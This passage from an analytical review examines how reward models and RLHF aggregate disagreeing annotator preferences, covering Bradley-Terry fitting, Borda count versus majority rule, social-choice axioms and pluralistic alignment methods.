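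Sometimes one response can satisfy both sides, like the position paper's reply that is both short and free of discrimination. Finding one depends on knowing the annotators' reasons. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that a choice between two outputs doesn't by itself show which principles the annotator put first. In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. Annotators may favour different replies depending on whether they care most about accuracy, referral to a doctor or reducing the user's anxiety. These aims are partly compatible, and a calm, accurate reply that suggests seeing a doctor could serve all three.

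### Views that should not count

Developers can preserve disagreement and still reject some answers. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators might reasonably label "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They admit that the limits are much harder to set for social norms, and ask developers to state them before labelling begins. The idea of a target group needs limits too. The groups for which Fleisig reports results include people who are racist, since some texts attack them. Taken literally, her fourth premise would give racists a special say over texts that criticise racism. To avoid this, a developer has to decide which groups have a legitimate complaint, and can't do so on the basis of group membership or experience.

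Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think annotators' preferences are the wrong standard altogether. People reward answers that agree with them, and non-expert raters mistake fluency and confidence for quality. Many widespread values are also harmful. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They write that faithfully representing every group's typical prejudices merely "gives bias a menu." They propose that developers train AI for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow pluralism only where those limits are not at issue.

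Their criticism counts against majorities at least as much as against minorities. They share one of Fleisig's complaints, that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever the annotation budget happened to cover. They answer the charge that their limits are Western values by saying that each limit has an external test, such as whether a statement matches reality. But the tests don't cover all of their examples. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so lawfulness doesn't rule it out. The case against it depends on evidence of harm and a judgement about how much that harm matters.

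Checking accuracy can settle the matter when a post makes a false claim about a group's crime rate, but not when annotators disagree about whether a true statement phrased with contempt is offensive. Kazeev and Phan say that values without an external test "must be aggregated". For many of the texts that concern Fleisig, a developer who adopts their limits therefore still has to decide whose judgements to aggregate and how much weight to give each.

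## What the argument means for reward models

Fleisig's fifth premise is that models trained on human feedback inherit the problem with majority labels. Most of the evidence so far concerns ratings of offensive text, where a developer decides how to combine them. With a reward model, the fitting procedure does much of the combining, so whether the premise holds depends on how that procedure handles disagreement among raters.

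### From choices to scores

The standard procedure uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links pairwise choices to scores. If two responses to a prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Only the gap between the scores matters. If 60% of choices favour A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% do, it is about 2.2.

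The formula models a split as if all annotators shared the same scores and sometimes picked the lower-scored response. But the same 60% would appear if three-fifths of annotators always chose A and the rest always chose B, or if 20% always chose A and the other 80% had no preference and tossed a coin. The score gap is 0.41 in all three cases.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no method can separate these cases using only anonymous forced choices. Asking the same people twice helps tell them apart. If everyone wavers, one annotator's two answers will differ 48% of the time, as often as two different annotators' answers do. If the camps are firm, one annotator's answers will never differ. The proof assumes independent answers, so it would fail if annotators remembered their first choice. Letting annotators answer "neither" reveals how many have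 no preference. So a developer who follows Fleisig's advice and keeps every vote may still not know what a split means, unless the records identify the voters and some people voted twice.

Two other steps can make the 40% almost disappear. Before the fitting, developers may replace several annotators' choices with the majority's, which makes a 60% split look the same as unanimity. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard. After the fitting, developers train the language model to earn high rewards while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. A setting called β fixes the size of the penalty. If the model originally gives A and B equally often and the reward gap is 0.41, the standard objective implies that the trained model should give A 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% when β is 0.1. This is a calculation from the usual formula,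 not a result that Fleisig reports.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices of people who disagree ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. When there are more than two responses, this ranking can differ from majority rule.

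Suppose 51 voters rank three responses A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 51 votes to 49, so it wins every pairwise majority. But B wins the Borda count with 149 points, one from each of the 51 voters and two from each of the 49, while A gets only 102, two from each of the 51. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts B about 0.71 above A, which predicts that 67% of voters prefer B to A, although only 49% do.

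B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, whereas 49 voters rank A last. In this case the standard procedure protects a large minority from the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* objects that RLHF violates majority rule and proposes a voting rule that satisfies it, which would choose A. So "majority aggregation" describes reward models only loosely, and making them follow majorities more closely could leave a minority worse off.

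With only two options, Borda count and majority rule always agree, and neither accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and must learn whether to mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer other content, but a few need the information to afford college. Both methods would leave the grants out, although mentioning them would do more good on average.

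More votes would not solve this, because comparisons alone are generally not enough to determine which response has the highest average benefit. Bradley-Terry scores put responses in the right order if people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every response. That is unlikely in the cases that worry Fleisig, since a joke about an ethnic group will probably divide people more sharply than a recipe. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving strong preferences more weight could favour people with extreme views.

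The Borda proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. But the example also shows that, even without unusual data, the winner can depend on which inferior responses the developer included. Every voter prefers B to C, yet without C, A would beat B by 51 to 49.

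### How a reward model differs from an election

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them, but a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. Dai and Fleisig adapt social choice theory to this task by describing each prompt-response pair as a list of features and each person as a list of weights on those features. A person's score for a response is the weighted sum of the features. Dai and Fleisig also treat annotators as a sample from a population, so it is possible to ask whether a reward model reflects the preferences of people outside that sample.

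They then rewrite several axioms, the properties that theorists require of a good voting rule. Unanimity, for example, becomes a requirement about unseen cases. If everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than a set margin, the reward model must score the preferred response higher by more than that margin. Some axioms don't carry over, such as the requirement that an option most voters rank first should win, which has no clear equivalent when the aim is to score every option.

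Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency differs from the original more than its name suggests. Traditionally, a rule is Condorcet consistent if it elects any option that beats every rival by a majority. Dai and Fleisig instead compare responses by their average advantage across the population, which they say captures "the idea of majority preference". This average can contradict the majority. If 60% of people gain 1 from a response and 40% lose 2, the average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Most people want the response, but the new axiom requires a lower score for it if the margin is small enough.

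This is a standard of average welfare, which suits Fleisig's concern for people with a lot at stake better than the traditional axiom does. But the annotators' votes would show only a 60–40 split in favour, so a reward model fitted to those votes would get the case wrong.

Dai and Fleisig put more emphasis on distortion, the welfare lost because votes omit strength of preference. Theorists measure it by the worst case among all the preferences that could have produced the same votes. If the 40% stood to lose 20 each instead of 2, the average would fall to −7.4 with the votes unchanged. In Dai and Fleisig's example, someone likes both long answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but cares much more about avoiding stereotypes. They suggest looking for a reward model that does well even under the least favourable weights consistent with the votes, but they don't build one. They also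 cite mixed evidence on Borda count. Its distortion has no upper limit when an election picks a single winner, but numerical experiments suggest that the method is close to the best possible when the output is a ranking.

In 2024 Dai and Fleisig considered strategic voting "a less pressing concern" for RLHF, because there are so many possible responses and the output is a scoring function. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dirk Hovy, 2026) studies a setting where it matters more, public leaderboards that rank language models by users' pairwise votes. In over 100,000 votes on 55 models, including or excluding one family of models moved others by up to four places, though chance accounts for some of that. In simulations, adding irrelevant models raised a chosen model by as many as 15 places. Giving less weight to wins by weak models cut this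 maximum to 8 but slightly increased the average rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The two papers are compatible, since a leaderboard has few options, open voting and a ranking that companies badly want to top. But the influence of irrelevant options comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it could affect a reward model even if every annotator is honest.

### What other rules would do for a minority

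In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues want developers to choose the aggregation rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same responses, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before the developer trains a reward model. In another, a model predicts individual ratings from people's characteristics, much as Fleisig's 2023 model does, and the developer combines the predictions for a sample that represents everyone affected. A minority would then get its proportional share even if few of its members were annotators. It would get more only if the developer gave its members' votes extra weight, which the proposal allows. They also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree, but warn that this could divide people unnecessarily or create AIs with conflicting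 goals.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, look for aggregation rules with formal guarantees. They study reward models that, like Dai and Fleisig's, score a response by a weighted sum of its features. For these models, Bradley-Terry fitting no longer reproduces Borda count and can even rank B above A when every voter prefers A. Their replacement rule prevents this. It also follows the majority on every pair whenever the majority's choices form a consistent ranking that such a reward model can express. A minority gains from the unanimity guarantee only when it agrees with everyone else. In the example with 51 and 49 voters, the majority guarantee would put A first, even though the 49 like it least.

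In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) offer the strongest protection for minority groups. Their method sorts the preference data into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off, regardless of its size. They also prove a lower bound on how far a single reward model must differ from a group's own. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In a test with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. A language model trained on a single reward model produced very positive text and ignored length.

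But this can give more power to careless or prejudiced annotators, as can the inequality-averse rules that Sorensen and colleagues describe. A method that finds groups by their preferences may also separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones, without identifying the people a text demeans.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve the proportions of annotators' preferences without identifying groups. They train several reward models so that, if 40% of annotators prefer response B to response A, models with 40% of the total weight score B higher. Each reward model can then be used to train a separate language model, and together the language models can support any of the three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues define. Halpern's team tested the method on four datasets, one of which used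 AI scores in place of human annotators. Two to four reward models were enough to match the splits in preferences better than any single reward model that always ranks one response above the other.

This preserves a minority's share of the votes but gives it no extra say on the matters that affect it most. The authors also prove that developers lose little accuracy by removing the reward models that disagree most with the population. By their measure, a group of 10% that opposed an otherwise united population on every question could count as an outlier. A target group that objected only to texts about itself would probably disagree too rarely to count as one.

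Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each response, so that a developer can judge the response by the low end of its range. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of which response was more helpful with judgments of which was less harmful. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into misbehaving. Judging responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The conflict in this data was between two sets of instructions. If the conflict were between people, the same caution would allow a few strong objections to rule out a response, whether or not they were justified.

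### Disagreement about length and format

The main objection to extending Fleisig's argument from offensive text to chatbots is that people comparing chatbot responses mostly disagree about things other than offensiveness. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of such comparisons, in which annotators' preferences diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, often assigning more than one cause to the same disagreement.

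| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. No target group has a special claim to decide which response is better. Fleisig's first premise also sets aside disagreements caused by unclear requests. So her moral argument for giving some people more say probably applies to a minority of the disagreements in these datasets.

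The last two rows matter more for her case. They include a prompt asking why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other rejected the assumption. Latino annotators could well have relevant experience and a stake in which response is preferred. HelpSteer2 had no such disagreements in the sample, which suggests that their frequency depends heavily on the prompts a developer selects. Annotators' preferences about style may also differ by group. Xu and Jurgens point out that people from different groups can read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. Zhang and colleagues' categories describe the responses, so we can't tell from them whether the annotators on each side had different backgrounds.

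The same study supports another part of the fifth premise. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to individual preferences rather than mistakes, and they found that standard reward models represent it badly. Score gaps were similar for contested and agreed pairs, although contested pairs should in theory have smaller ones. This was true even when the researchers trained on every annotator's choice. Using small gaps to detect strongly contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing, with their Bradley-Terry models scoring 0.44 to 0.49 on a measure where chance is 0.5. Reward models that predicted a spread of opinion had better but still modest scores of 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other.

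### Changing who gives the feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters whose feedback a model learns from. The researchers had 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rate five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. They then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups, using the same amount of data from each group they compared.

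Models trained on women's ratings produced text that was 3.5 points less toxic, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or white participants' instead of Black participants', raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points. These effects are small but statistically significant. Agreement within each group was low, as it was for the offensive-text ratings, so a group's ratings can shift a model even when its members don't share one view.

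The method of combining ratings made a larger difference. Compared with the untrained models, toxicity fell by 24.2 points when the researchers kept every rating, 22.9 when they averaged them, and 15.8 when they used the majority vote. Using only responses on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 3.9 points, perhaps partly because raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, which left little data. This is good evidence against majority vote, but not against averaging, which did about as well as keeping every rating.

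The experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models, because it used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The scoring also raises Fleisig's question of whose standard to use. GPT-4o-mini judged the toxicity and emotional awareness of the finished models' responses, and its judgements matched human experts' 85% of the time. But Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so the two groups may have different standards, and a single judge cannot show which is better. The participants did not rate the finished models, so the experiment does not show whether any group got a model it would prefer.
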